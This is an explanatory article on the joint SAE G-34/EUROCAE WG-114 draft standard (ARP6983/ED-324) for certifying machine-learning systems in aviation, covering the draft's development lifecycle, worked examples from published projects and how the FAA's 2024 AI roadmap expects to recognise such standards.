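# The SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 machine-learning standards and the FAA's AI roadmap

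## Why existing aviation standards did not fit machine learning, and the committee formed in response (2019–2021)

SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 form a joint committee that has worked since 2019 on the first aviation standard for developing and certifying systems that contain machine learning. SAE International is an American association of engineers that publishes technical standards. EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, does similar work for aviation in Europe. In machine learning, a computer derives a program's behaviour from example data, whereas conventional software follows instructions written by a programmer.

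The committee's draft is a single text, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The text matters in the United States because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said in its 2024 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance that it would use industry standards "as appropriate" when deciding whether a design meets its rules.

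### How a design earns approval

Aviation regulators mostly write rules about results. Paragraph 25.1309, the rule that applies most broadly to onboard equipment on large aeroplanes, sets the permitted probability of a failure according to the harm it could do. It does not specify how engineers should write the software or lay out the circuits. To show that a design meets the regulation, a manufacturer uses a means of compliance, which is a method the regulator accepts for that purpose. The method usually comes from a consensus standard, which an industry body agrees through open drafting, comment and ballot. Such a standard is voluntary and has official standing only once a regulator recognizes it. The FAA does this in an advisory circular (AC), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it in its counterpart, the Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC). A manufacturer may still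 propose another method but must justify it.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the chain of standards for a large aeroplane, which starts with ARP4754A, SAE's guide to developing aircraft systems. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, break them into smaller ones and allocate them to systems. They then use ARP4761, the companion guide to safety assessment, to work out how each function's failure would affect the aircraft. The severity of the worst outcome determines the function's design assurance level (DAL), although engineers may also take account of architectural protection such as a redundant channel.

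| DAL | Failure class | What the failure could do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Destroy the aircraft or kill many of the people aboard |
| B | Hazardous | Cut safety margins severely; seriously injure or kill a few people |
| C | Major | Cut safety margins or raise crew workload significantly; possibly injure people |
| D | Minor | Reduce safety margins or raise crew workload slightly |
| E | No safety effect | Nothing that bears on safety |

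Ground systems, such as those for air traffic management, have scales of their own, the assurance level (AL) and the software assurance level (SWAL).

Requirements then flow down to the items, the hardware and software at the lowest level of the design. DO-254 covers electronic hardware and DO-178C covers software. The whole chain is based on the idea that no feasible amount of testing can show a complex system to be free of mistakes. Developers must therefore also provide evidence that they looked for mistakes at every step, and a higher DAL requires more of this evidence.

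To produce that evidence for software, developers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, refine those into low-level requirements, and write source code from the low-level ones. They record the links between these stages in both directions (traceability). They also write tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. At DAL C, the tests must reach every statement. At DAL B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at DAL A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change its outcome. Code that the tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

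### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A warning that sounds when an aircraft descends below a set height with its landing gear up can be specified in one sentence. A reviewer can find the height comparison in the source code, and a tester can try heights just above and just below the threshold. A function that finds a runway in a camera image might instead use a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with numerical settings called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on a large set of example images.

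The first difficulty is writing the requirements. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), written by two co-chairs of WG-114 and one of its subgroup leaders, gives pedestrian detection as an example of a task that is hard to specify. Runway detection is no easier, because nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle. The labelled images therefore serve as part of the specification. But if the images are the specification, engineers have nothing to check them against, and a set with no snow-covered runways would be correct by definition. Someone still has to state, independently of the data, the conditions in which the system must work.

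Traceability also fails. The code that runs a network is a few generic loops of multiplication and addition that could equally run a speech recogniser. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) identifies a gap in the certification process because lines of code are difficult to map to requirements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, locates the problem in the weights, which humans cannot interpret. A reviewer cannot tell which requirement a weight of 0.037 serves, or whether 0.038 would be a mistake.

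Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but the result means very little because every input passes through the same loops and exercises every neuron to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore yield 100% coverage. The runway detector would pass on its first image. Delseny and colleagues warn more generally that existing standards may miss the intent of certification even when they can be applied to machine learning. Coverage is probably the clearest example, since a developer could meet DO-178C's coverage requirement and learn nothing about unintended behaviour.

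Machine learning also changes the meaning of error, which under DO-178C is a mistake that somebody finds and corrects. Delseny and colleagues identify three kinds of error that remain in a trained model even when nobody has made a mistake. The family of models the developer chose may not contain the true function, the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, and the training algorithm may not find the best available solution. The developer therefore has to estimate how much error is left and persuade a regulator that the aircraft can tolerate it. Moving the model on board adds another source of discrepancy, because engineers train it on powerful computers and then run it on much smaller avionics processors.

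The severity of these problems depends on the DAL. At DAL D, DO-178C does not require structural coverage or a trace from source code to low-level requirements, so two of the worst problems do not arise. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) uses these looser requirements to propose a development workflow for low-criticality systems that aims to fit the existing framework without new regulations. The paper acknowledges that machine learning is incompatible with the fine-grained traceability and coverage measures in the industry's standards. A developer might therefore be able to use the old standards for an advisory function at DAL D, but would have no accepted way to produce the missing evidence for a function at DAL C or above.

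### The founding of the committee

SAE International (2019) announced G-34 on 19 June 2019, during the Paris Airshow, and traced the idea to an expert panel on AI at its Aerospace Standards Summit the previous October. G-34 would focus first on systems critical to performing and managing flight. EUROCAE announced WG-114 the same day, to cover both aerial vehicles and ground systems (*New working group*, 2019). WG-114 held its kick-off meeting at the end of August. According to *AI in aviation* (Olivio, 2024), the two groups held their first joint plenary in March 2020.

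EUROCAE's notice justified new approaches to certification on the ground that AI, unlike other avionics software, has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Bezzecchi and colleagues reject that description, arguing that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable and that similar inputs produce consistent responses. Both views have some basis. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights, but once the developer freezes the weights, the same input normally gives the same output. The old standards do not fit because nobody can work out from the requirements how the frozen model will respond to a new input.

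Mark Roboff, G-34's first chair, thought the committee should accept this opacity and work around it. In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* (2020), he pointed out that regulators already license human pilots on the basis of ground school and a check ride, though nobody can read their neurons. The equivalent for a network would be to decide when training data represent the real world well enough and how demanding simulators and test procedures should be. The comparison describes the committee's problem fairly, but it is a weaker argument for trusting a network that passes. People tend to fail in familiar ways, so an examiner who watches a candidate land in a crosswind can infer a lot about how they would handle a slightly stronger one, but a network can succeed on one image and fail on another that looks identical to a human.

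Roboff expected a standard by autumn 2022. In a February 2021 keynote, Gabreau and colleagues still gave 2022 as the date for the first issue, which would cover only models that finish learning before they enter service. A second issue, on other AI techniques, was to follow in 2024.

### The gap analysis

The committee first had to establish what was wrong with the existing standards. EUROCAE wanted the first report, which covered these problems, within six months, but it took 22. SAE published it as AIR6988 and EUROCAE as ER-022, both with the subtitle "Statement of Concerns".

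SAE International's record for *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) dates the 61-page document to 30 April 2021, while EUROCAE's working-group page lists 31 December 2020. The SAE date is better supported, because EUROCAE's notice for *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) announced the publication on 5 May 2021, and the working-group page appears to round dates to the end of a period. For example, the page dates the committee's later report on terminology to 31 December 2024, while the committee's own slides give 12 December.

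The committee reviewed the standards described above for systems, safety assessment, software and hardware, together with DO-278A and ED-153, which cover software in ground systems. AIN (2021), an aviation news service, reported that the document also surveyed AI techniques, proposed airborne and ground use cases, and set out a staged plan for the future standard.

Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize the committee's concerns. Existing assurance methods do not address probabilistic designs or specifications derived from data, which makes requirements harder to capture and trace. A model's quality is limited by its training data, and gaps in the data can cause unintended behaviour that is hard to detect with conventional checks. Designers and users may be unable to explain a model's output. The committee also worried about combining models with conventional systems, because a model's performance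 is measured statistically and the systems around it must tolerate that uncertainty.

Gabreau and colleagues noted in their keynote that models rely on correlations, while an explanation needs causes. They also noted that a pilot, a software developer, a regulator and an accident investigator each need a different explanation.

The committee concluded that traditional development assurance could not give adequate confidence on its own. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), an industry research cooperative, had reached much the same view in a May 2020 study. EUROCAE had already assumed that existing standards would fall short, since its notice described the purpose as finding out "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". Because the committee found traditional assurance insufficient only on its own, it could leave DO-178C and the other standards in force and plan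 an additional layer for the trained model, between the system and its items.

### Who writes the text, and how

By early 2021 the committee had more than 500 engineers, according to a keynote by Gabreau and colleagues. They came from aircraft, engine and component makers, drone and air-taxi companies, technology suppliers, airlines and research. Public bodies taking part included the FAA, EASA, the Canadian and Brazilian regulators (TCCA and ANAC), NASA and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) slides also list universities among the contributors.

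Far fewer people do the regular work. SAE Update (2024), an SAE magazine, reported that an average of 40 members attended the 24th plenary in person and more than 100 joined online. Embraer hosted the meeting in São José dos Campos, Brazil, in December 2023.

People from industry hold the main posts. In late October 2026 EUROCAE listed Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales as chairs, Radoslaw Zakrzewski of Simmonds Precision Products as secretary, and David Redman of AVSI as document editor.

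Subgroups draft the content, and the Gabreau and colleagues keynote set out the method used by the one responsible for the development lifecycle. Its members first agree on a generic sequence of steps for building a model. They list every way a fault could enter at each step, such as wrong labels on training images, and establish the worst credible effect of each fault on the trained model. They write objectives only for faults whose worst effect could harm safety. Each objective is meant to prevent the fault or catch the resulting error, and is graded by DAL, AL or SWAL. Finally, they turn the results into guidance text. This method gives a reason for everything it requires of developers, but it can only guard against faults the subgroup has thought of.

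The full committee then agrees on the draft in plenary, and each parent body reviews it separately, SAE by ballot and EUROCAE by open consultation. Urban Air Mobility News' *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification* described one such round, in which the committee completed Draft 7 at a plenary in Brussels and EUROCAE then invited comments from members and non-members. The committee works through the comments, and SAE can ballot the revised text again.

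Regulators take part in this process as liaisons. They see drafts early and can object before the text is final, and the committee learns what they are likely to accept. At the December 2023 plenary, for example, participants compared the draft's objectives with those in EASA's guidance on machine learning. Regulators' participation does not make the standard an accepted means of compliance. DO-178C, also written by an international committee, became one because the FAA and EASA each recognized it in a separate document, the AC and the AMC. ARP6983 would need the same step, and a regulator that helped draft the standard could still recognize only part of it, attach conditions or decline to recognize it.

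The regulators have used that freedom to criticize the committee's work. In February 2024, Paula Olivio of Embraer, then the committee's vice chair, wrote in SAE Update that its results had "received robust backing" from EASA, ANAC and the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues have since reported that EASA doubted the standard would arrive in time for its own rulemaking, and that the FAA objected to the emphasis on how developers build a model over evaluation of the model they deploy.

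## What the draft standard asks a developer to do (2021–2025)

The committee's standard began with a different prefix and a broader title. The StandICT.eu catalogue entry *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists it as AS6983, a "process standard" for developing and certifying safety-related products that implement AI. By August 2025 it was ARP6983, a set of "development and assurance guidelines" for systems and equipment implemented with machine learning. SAE uses AS for Aerospace Standards and ARP for Aerospace Recommended Practices, so the new prefix puts the text in the same class as ARP4754A.

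The prefix changed from AS to ARP before the title changed. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) cited a February 2023 draft as AS6983. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) used the ARP number with the old title. The later, narrower title mostly described what the draft already contained. Committee members had described a machine learning lifecycle as the core of AS6983 in a 2022 article, *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*.

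The committee also published a vocabulary, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), which EUROCAE numbers ER-027. Its 25 pages classify the AI techniques that aeronautical products might use. Its scope excludes guidance, objectives and safety considerations, so it gives developers no real requirements to comply with. EUROCAE (2024) announced it on 12 December 2024 as a common language for industry and regulators. The standard needs a common language because its first issue allows some techniques and excludes others.

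### What the first issue covers

SAE International and EUROCAE described the standard's scope, as of Draft 7, in slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025. The first issue applies to airborne equipment and air traffic systems, for both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It allows only models that are trained on examples labelled with the right answer (supervised learning) and that stop learning before they enter service. It does not cover information security or human factors.

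The developer must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, the conventional study of the effects of each possible failure. If the resulting assurance level is more stringent than DAL C for an airborne item, or AL 3 or SWAL 2 for a ground system, the developer cannot use the standard. For airborne items, this limits the standard to functions whose failure would be Major at worst. A runway detector that advises a pilot might qualify, but one that steers an automatic landing almost certainly would not.

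The limit on techniques can also exclude safeguards. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, followed the text that EUROCAE issued for consultation in 2025. Their system uses one model to estimate the helicopter's weight and another to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The second model learns without labels, so the standard does not cover it, and the engineers left it out of their assurance work. A developer who wants such a monitor has to justify it some other way.

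### The constituent and the two Vs

The draft calls the extra layer between the system and its items the machine learning constituent (MLC). It consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run, and the developer treats it as a single entity for assurance. For the weight estimator, the MLC includes a check that inputs are within range, a step that rescales them, the model, and a step that converts its output back to kilograms.

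The committee divides MLCs into two categories in its slides. A category 1 MLC contains items, as when a model runs across a software item and a separate hardware accelerator. A category 2 MLC is part of one item. The weight estimator appears to belong in category 2, because it shares a software item with conventional code for input, output and data recording. The category determines where developers switch from the new process to the old ones.

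Work on the MLC follows a W-shaped lifecycle. In the first V, the developer designs and checks a trained model. In the second, the developer implements the model on the target system and checks it again. The lifecycle is meant to provide learning assurance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the machine learning process and that the MLC meets its requirements at the necessary level of performance.

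| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Requirements and architecture | MLC requirements, operational design domain, logical architecture |
| Data management | Training, validation and test datasets, with links to the operational design domain |
| Model design and training | Trained model and a full description of it |
| Validation | Findings that the requirements and architecture are correct and complete |
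| Verification | Results showing that the data and trained model meet their requirements |
| Implementation | Software and hardware records under DO-178C and DO-254 |
| Replication check | Comparison of the deployed model with the trained one |

A higher assurance level calls for more objectives and more evidence. For example, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) write in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* that developers should demonstrate the high quality of their datasets, or at least of the test set for low-criticality applications. The second V also uses DO-178C's grading of structural coverage by assurance level. Within each level, the objectives set the result to achieve, and the developer chooses the method.

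### Requirements

The developer first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system must work. This provides an independent statement of those conditions, which a set of training images cannot supply. Kaakai and colleagues, whose terms the committee planned to adopt, describe the domain through parameters such as weather, altitude, speed and sensor health, each with a permitted range and sometimes a distribution.

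In one example, the MLC for a function used during takeoff must handle speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developer has too little data from airports below sea level, so the model's domain starts at sea level. The rest of the MLC must then stop inputs from lower altitudes reaching the model, for instance by passing them to a conventional function.

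Range checks of this kind catch only some bad inputs. A scaling error might turn 20,000 feet into 2,000, which looks like an ordinary takeoff. Kaakai and colleagues call this an inlier and suggest comparing it with a different source of data. A novelty is harder to deal with. If the developer defined the domain by altitude and speed alone, a very hot day might produce inputs that are within both ranges but mean something different from what they meant in the training data. The system cannot easily detect this in flight, because a developer who had known that temperature mattered would have made it a parameter. The only real protection is to choose the parameters well at the start.

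The developer also has to decide how often the model may be wrong. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives an acceptable error rate for a camera system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "no entry" sign. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, reports that parts of this work informed the committee, but the method is Pai's own and is not taken from the draft.

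Pilots still watch for the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates the loss or malfunction of the alert as Minor, with a permitted probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which traces how failures combine, allots a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the system missing a sign. The assessment assumes two signs per flight, so the limit for each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 5,000 signs.

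The system does not have to succeed on every image. It examines 12 in a row and confirms a sign if at least six of them show one, so it fails only when the model misses the sign in seven or more. If the model misses the sign in any one image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *pⁱ* · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

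Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. The failure probability reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai uses this value of *p* as the limit on the model's generalization error, which is its error rate over all the inputs it could receive, and sets a stricter limit of 0.1 on the error rate measured in testing. At 0.1, the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowed 2 × 10⁻⁴.

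A measured rate can differ from the true one by chance, so Pai also calculates how much test data the developer needs. The tolerance ε is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, or 0.012, and the accepted chance δ of exceeding it is one in a thousand. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives a minimum of ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) samples, or 26,393 independent images.

A model that misses the sign in one image out of ten becomes a system that misses about one sign in 20,000. Nearly all of that improvement comes from assuming that the images fail independently, which is false here. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and must detect the sign from 85 metres. Allowing three seconds for the pilot to react, plus the distance needed to brake, leaves little more than one second for detection. Twelve images taken in that time are nearly identical, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide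 it in the others. If all 12 always failed together, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowance.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the formula is for setting requirements and that the developer must verify the finished system with realistic, correlated sequences. That defence works only if the developer tests the 2 × 10⁻⁴ target directly. Demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss, so the per-image figure is a useful design target but weak evidence of safety.

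The derivation also assumes a working camera, no other objects that resemble the sign, and a stable mix of operating conditions. It leaves out false alarms and misclassified signs, and Pai says this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Data

The operational design domain then has to become something a developer can check in a dataset. Cappi and colleagues do this for a runway detector. At system level they describe the approach by six parameters, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point and a descent angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. They translate these into properties of images, such as where the runway appears and how large it is. The draft calls for data quality requirements on such properties, and the paper applies four:

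- The source must suit the purpose.
- The data must cover the whole domain.
- Each parameter must follow its specified distribution.
- The labels must be accurate.

Developers must also trace the data to the domain in both directions, so that every part of the domain has data and no data falls outside it.

The available data can change the domain. Cappi and colleagues generated most of their images with Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the detector to clear daylight. They later removed the restriction by adding a flight simulator. Narrowing the domain is legitimate if the system's designers accept the new limit, but safety then depends partly on whatever keeps the detector from being used at night.

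Their check for representativeness is less convincing, because they assumed that the test set reflected the domain and compared the training set with it. The two sets could match and still both differ from real landings in the same way. Cappi and colleagues left comparing synthetic images with real ones to future work.

Belcaid and colleagues chose to follow an interim draft of the standard to gain confidence in their design for a ground system that uses a camera to spot drones entering a protected area. Their specification said that a drone could appear anywhere in the image, but 70% of the objects in the original dataset were in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on it might have learned to look for drones only there. The engineers cropped and recombined the images until the positions were evenly spread, which also helped to make the dataset more than three times as large. This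 corrected the bias in position, but the cropped copies added no new drones and were not independent of the originals.

### Training, validation and verification

In the model design step, the developer chooses a type of model, trains it and adjusts it to meet the requirements. Belcaid and colleagues needed at least 90% accuracy in the two nearer zones, at least 80% in the farthest, and an answer within 50 milliseconds. They tried two kinds of network with similar accuracy and rejected the slower one. Shrinking the camera image to fit the network would have blurred distant drones, so for the farthest zone they cut the image into eight overlapping tiles.

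A developer needs both a validation dataset and a validation process, and the word "validation" has a different meaning in each. Machine learning engineers use the dataset to compare and tune models during training. The draft's validation process follows the aviation meaning, which is checking that the requirements themselves are right. It covers the MLC's requirements and architecture and, according to Cappi and colleagues, the operational design domain and the data quality requirements.

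The developer then checks the datasets, the data processing and the trained model against those requirements. For example, the helicopter weight estimator calculates weight at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power. Helicopters have no onboard sensor for their total weight, so operators otherwise add up cautious estimates for fuel, passengers and cargo. Valot and colleagues assumed DAL C and required a mean error below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. The mean error on 2,110 test samples was 1.9%.

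They also required 99% confidence that the error over the whole domain was within 5% of the test figure. One calculation gave a minimum of 1,811 samples. As a further check, they resampled the test results 10,000 times, and the upper limit on the mean error stayed below 2%. These figures account for chance in the choice of samples, but they would not show whether a kind of takeoff was missing from the data. A mean can also hide a few very large errors, which may matter more to a terrain warning system than the average. Valot and colleagues, unlike Pai, did not derive their threshold from a safety target.

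### Moving the model onto the aircraft

The second V begins with a complete description of the trained model, covering its calculations, their order and its weights. Engineers who had no part in the training should be able to build the same model from this description, and they do so under DO-178C or DO-254.

DO-178C starts from high-level software requirements, and Valot and colleagues found it unclear how these relate to the MLC requirements from the first V. They treated the two as identical, so the 3% limit on mean error became a software requirement with its own test. They stored the weights as a parameter data item, DO-178C's term for data that influences a program without changing its executable code. This would let them retrain the model later without redoing the evidence for the code.

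The difficulty with the drone detector was tracing its code. A version for an ordinary processor was easy to trace to the model but too slow. Running on a graphics processor made it fast enough, but that version used a closed-source Nvidia library that the engineers could not inspect. They replaced the library's matrix multiplication with their own, which was slower than Nvidia's but still met the time limit. Even then, they could trace the code only as far as Nvidia's drivers. The paper covers only part of the draft's process.

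The last step is to show that the deployed model keeps the trained model's performance. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) calls this semantics preservation and identifies it as the draft's main objective for implementation. It needs separate attention because processors round as they calculate, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers cannot check this item by item and must assess the model once it is integrated into the wider software or system.

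Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, work out how much a deployed model's output can differ from the trained model's. Suppose the requirement limits the mean error to *R* and the trained model achieves *m*. If the two outputs never differ by more than ε, the deployed model's mean error cannot exceed *m* + ε. Any ε up to *R* − *m* is therefore acceptable, at least on the inputs tested. For the weight estimator, this would allow a difference of up to 1.1% of maximum takeoff weight.

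In the helicopter project, the engineers used a much stricter criterion, which required identical output down to the last bit. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format on the test set, and eight matched exactly. In the ninth, the processor combined a multiplication and an addition into one instruction and rounded once instead of twice. The same processor and compiler matched when the engineers turned that instruction off. With an exact match, they could apply the trained model's accuracy results to the deployed model without measuring again.

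## How the FAA's 2024 roadmap expects to recognize the standard

Even if the committee finishes its standard without the FAA, an American manufacturer cannot count on it as a means of compliance until the agency accepts it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out the plan for reaching accepted methods. David Boulter, associate administrator for aviation safety, signed the 31-page document on 23 July 2024.

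### Origins and principles

The roadmap began with a 2022 recommendation from the FAA's Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee. *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA* (Pham, 2023) reproduces the findings of the committee's aircraft safety subcommittee, which reported that companies were reluctant to use machine learning in new products because they did not know how they would certify it. The subcommittee called other regulators' roadmaps "vague, ambiguous, and not useful", and wanted to know the order in which the FAA would publish guidance on systems of different criticality, on different kinds of training data, and on updating the model in a certified system.

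Trung Pham, the FAA's chief scientific and technical adviser on machine learning, planned to finish the roadmap in October 2023. According to his later presentation, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024), the agency discussed the text with industry that month and again in March 2024. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the FAA "quietly released" the roadmap at a meeting of specialists on 24 July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first.

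The roadmap has seven principles:

- Work within the aviation ecosystem, using existing rules and processes unless they prove inadequate.
- Focus on safety assurance and safety enhancements.
- Avoid personification, so that responsibility stays with the designer.
- Differentiate between learned AI and learning AI, which need separate assurance methods.
- Take an incremental approach, revising the methods as projects provide experience.
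- Leverage the safety continuum by gaining experience where the risk is lower.
- Leverage industry consensus standards.

Under the first principle, the FAA expects its existing regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI. Accepting ARP6983 should therefore need no new regulation. The FAA would only have to decide that the standard is a good way to meet the existing ones.

Learned AI is a model that the developer freezes before it enters service, while learning AI keeps changing in service. The FAA can assess a learned model once, as part of the design, and then rely on the monitoring it already requires for aircraft in service. If the manufacturer retrains the model on data from real flights, the new version needs separate assurance, which limits how often the manufacturer can issue updates. The FAA asks for "sufficient and proportional strategies" for assuring revised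 models but does not provide any, so the subcommittee's question about updates remains mostly unanswered.

A system that keeps learning in operation has no fixed version to assess, so the FAA would have to assess the learning process. The agency suggests that this may require new regulations and perhaps recurrent certification. It gives such systems low priority and expects them to remain at the research stage for more than three years. The first issue of ARP6983 excludes them, so the agency and the committee agree that fixed models should come first.

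The FAA and the committee agree less about how general the first guidance can be. The FAA doubts that a single guideline could define the evidence for every AI application. It prefers an incremental approach in which companies and its own engineers learn from individual projects, starting with functions whose failure would be Minor and moving to more critical ones later. The committee has tried to write one set of objectives for many kinds of product, although it has also kept to supervised learning and the lower assurance levels.

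The safety continuum is the range of risk society accepts for different kinds of flying, from scheduled airlines at the strictest end to experimental aircraft and small drones. The FAA suggests that DAL D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. The draft standard only goes up to DAL C, so a developer could not use it for an airliner's flight controls but might be able to use it for a drone's.

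### The wording on standards

The last principle is to use consensus standards "that provide acceptable means of compliance for aviation safety assurance, as appropriate". The FAA adds that it will help develop such standards and use them "as they are completed and applicable to aviation safety assurance". Its reasons are that widely adopted standards can align regulators with one another and that industry can revise a standard quickly as the technology changes.

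This wording does not bind the FAA to accept any particular standard. It is also nearly circular, because a standard provides an acceptable means of compliance only if the FAA accepts it. The roadmap sets no criteria or deadline for that decision.

The phrase "as appropriate" probably does not reflect particular doubt about G-34, because the FAA also applies it to its own future guidance and to its work with other regulators. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), a notice about small aeroplanes, cites a 1995 law and a government circular as the agency's basis for helping to develop consensus standards "where appropriate". The roadmap applies the same general policy to AI.

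### From projects and standards to guidance

The FAA expects to base its guidance on project experience and consensus standards, with research supporting this work. It encourages companies to start with low-criticality projects and uses issue papers to settle the questions each project raises. It supports G-34's work but also considers extending the existing documents for systems, software and software tools. It expects that different types of learning may need further standards, and plans to draw on work outside aviation, such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

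The first guidance would cover low-criticality neural networks that no longer learn. The FAA wrote that the timing would depend on the pace of experience, standards and technology. For highly critical learned systems, it thought methods shared with other regulators "might be possible in three to five years", which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2029.

| Milestone | Purpose | FAA's date |
|---|---|---|
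| Policy statement | Tell applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early | Draft in fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Policy memo | List considerations for the FAA and an applicant to start from | Draft in fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Certification position papers | Record settled policy for particular uses of AI | First quarter of 2026 |
| Advisory circulars | Turn settled policy into guidance harmonized with other regulators | To be determined |
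| G-34 and WG-114 standard | Assure the safety of learned AI | To be determined |
| Proposed second standard | Validate some learned models as black boxes | To be determined |

The FAA would write the position papers by generalizing from several issue papers on the same kind of use, then issue the circulars once policy was stable. It could do both without a finished ARP6983, and it does not promise that any circular will name the standard. A delay in the committee's work would therefore leave the FAA without one source of guidance but need not stop it from issuing its own.

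The proposed second standard would let developers validate a model as a black box, comparing its outputs with the right answers without examining its internal workings. The FAA thought this approach was adequate for only some learned models. It planned to suggest the standard at technical meetings and let the standards organizations decide which of them would write it.

The FAA does not appear to have published the policy statement, the memo or any position paper on AI by early December 2026, nearly two years after the planned date for the draft policy statement. Its page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts when last updated on 28 September 2026. That is weak evidence, because the page would not show a draft whose comment period had closed, and the FAA could be using the memo internally. But the policy statement cannot inform applicants, as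 intended, unless it is public.

Version I also appears to be the current edition of the roadmap, although the FAA called it a "living document" that it would update periodically. Head (2025), in *FAA to clarify its automation approach in forthcoming framework document*, reported that FAA officials had previewed a separate Automation Framework at a technical meeting on AI. The framework applies to highly automated aircraft systems whether or not they use AI, so it does not replace the roadmap.

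Research has produced more public material, though slowly. The final report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* evaluates current verification and validation methods. It came out in June 2026, although the work it covers ended in September 2024.

### What recognition would look like

The closest precedent is DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), better known as AC 20-115D, calls the standard "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance for airborne software. A manufacturer that chooses the circular's method must follow it "in all applicable respects", which includes meeting every objective for the software's assurance level and giving the FAA the supporting evidence on request.

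In this circular, the FAA endorsed the standard and added its own guidance on software that operators can load or modify after delivery. It also reserved the right to specify the software level required for a system's criticality, even where that differs from a section of DO-178C. The circular treats the EUROCAE edition as equivalent, and EASA recognizes the same standard in a parallel document, *AMC 20-115D* (2017). A developer can therefore use largely the same evidence with both regulators, and the industry hopes ARP6983 will provide the same benefit.

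The FAA took 19 months to recognize DO-178C. RTCA, the American body that publishes the standard, dated it 13 December 2011, and the FAA recognized it in July 2013 through an earlier circular, *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013). If ARP6983 appeared on EUROCAE's target date of 31 December 2026 and the FAA took equally long, a circular would follow in about August 2028. Recognition may take longer, because ARP6983 would be entirely new, whereas DO-178C revised a standard that the FAA already used.

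The FAA regulates small aeroplanes under Part 23 of its regulations and announces the standards it accepts for them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. These standards come from ASTM International, another standards body, which collects them under a single specification. *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency accepted the latest edition on 18 November 2026 as a means of compliance for 65 sections of Part 23.

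The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), which lists the conditions of this acceptance, shows how selective the agency can be. The FAA accepted many of the documents unchanged. In the one on systems and equipment, however, it rejected the tables that specify which aircraft each requirement applies to and left that decision to its own policy division. It also replaced some of the text on lightning protection.

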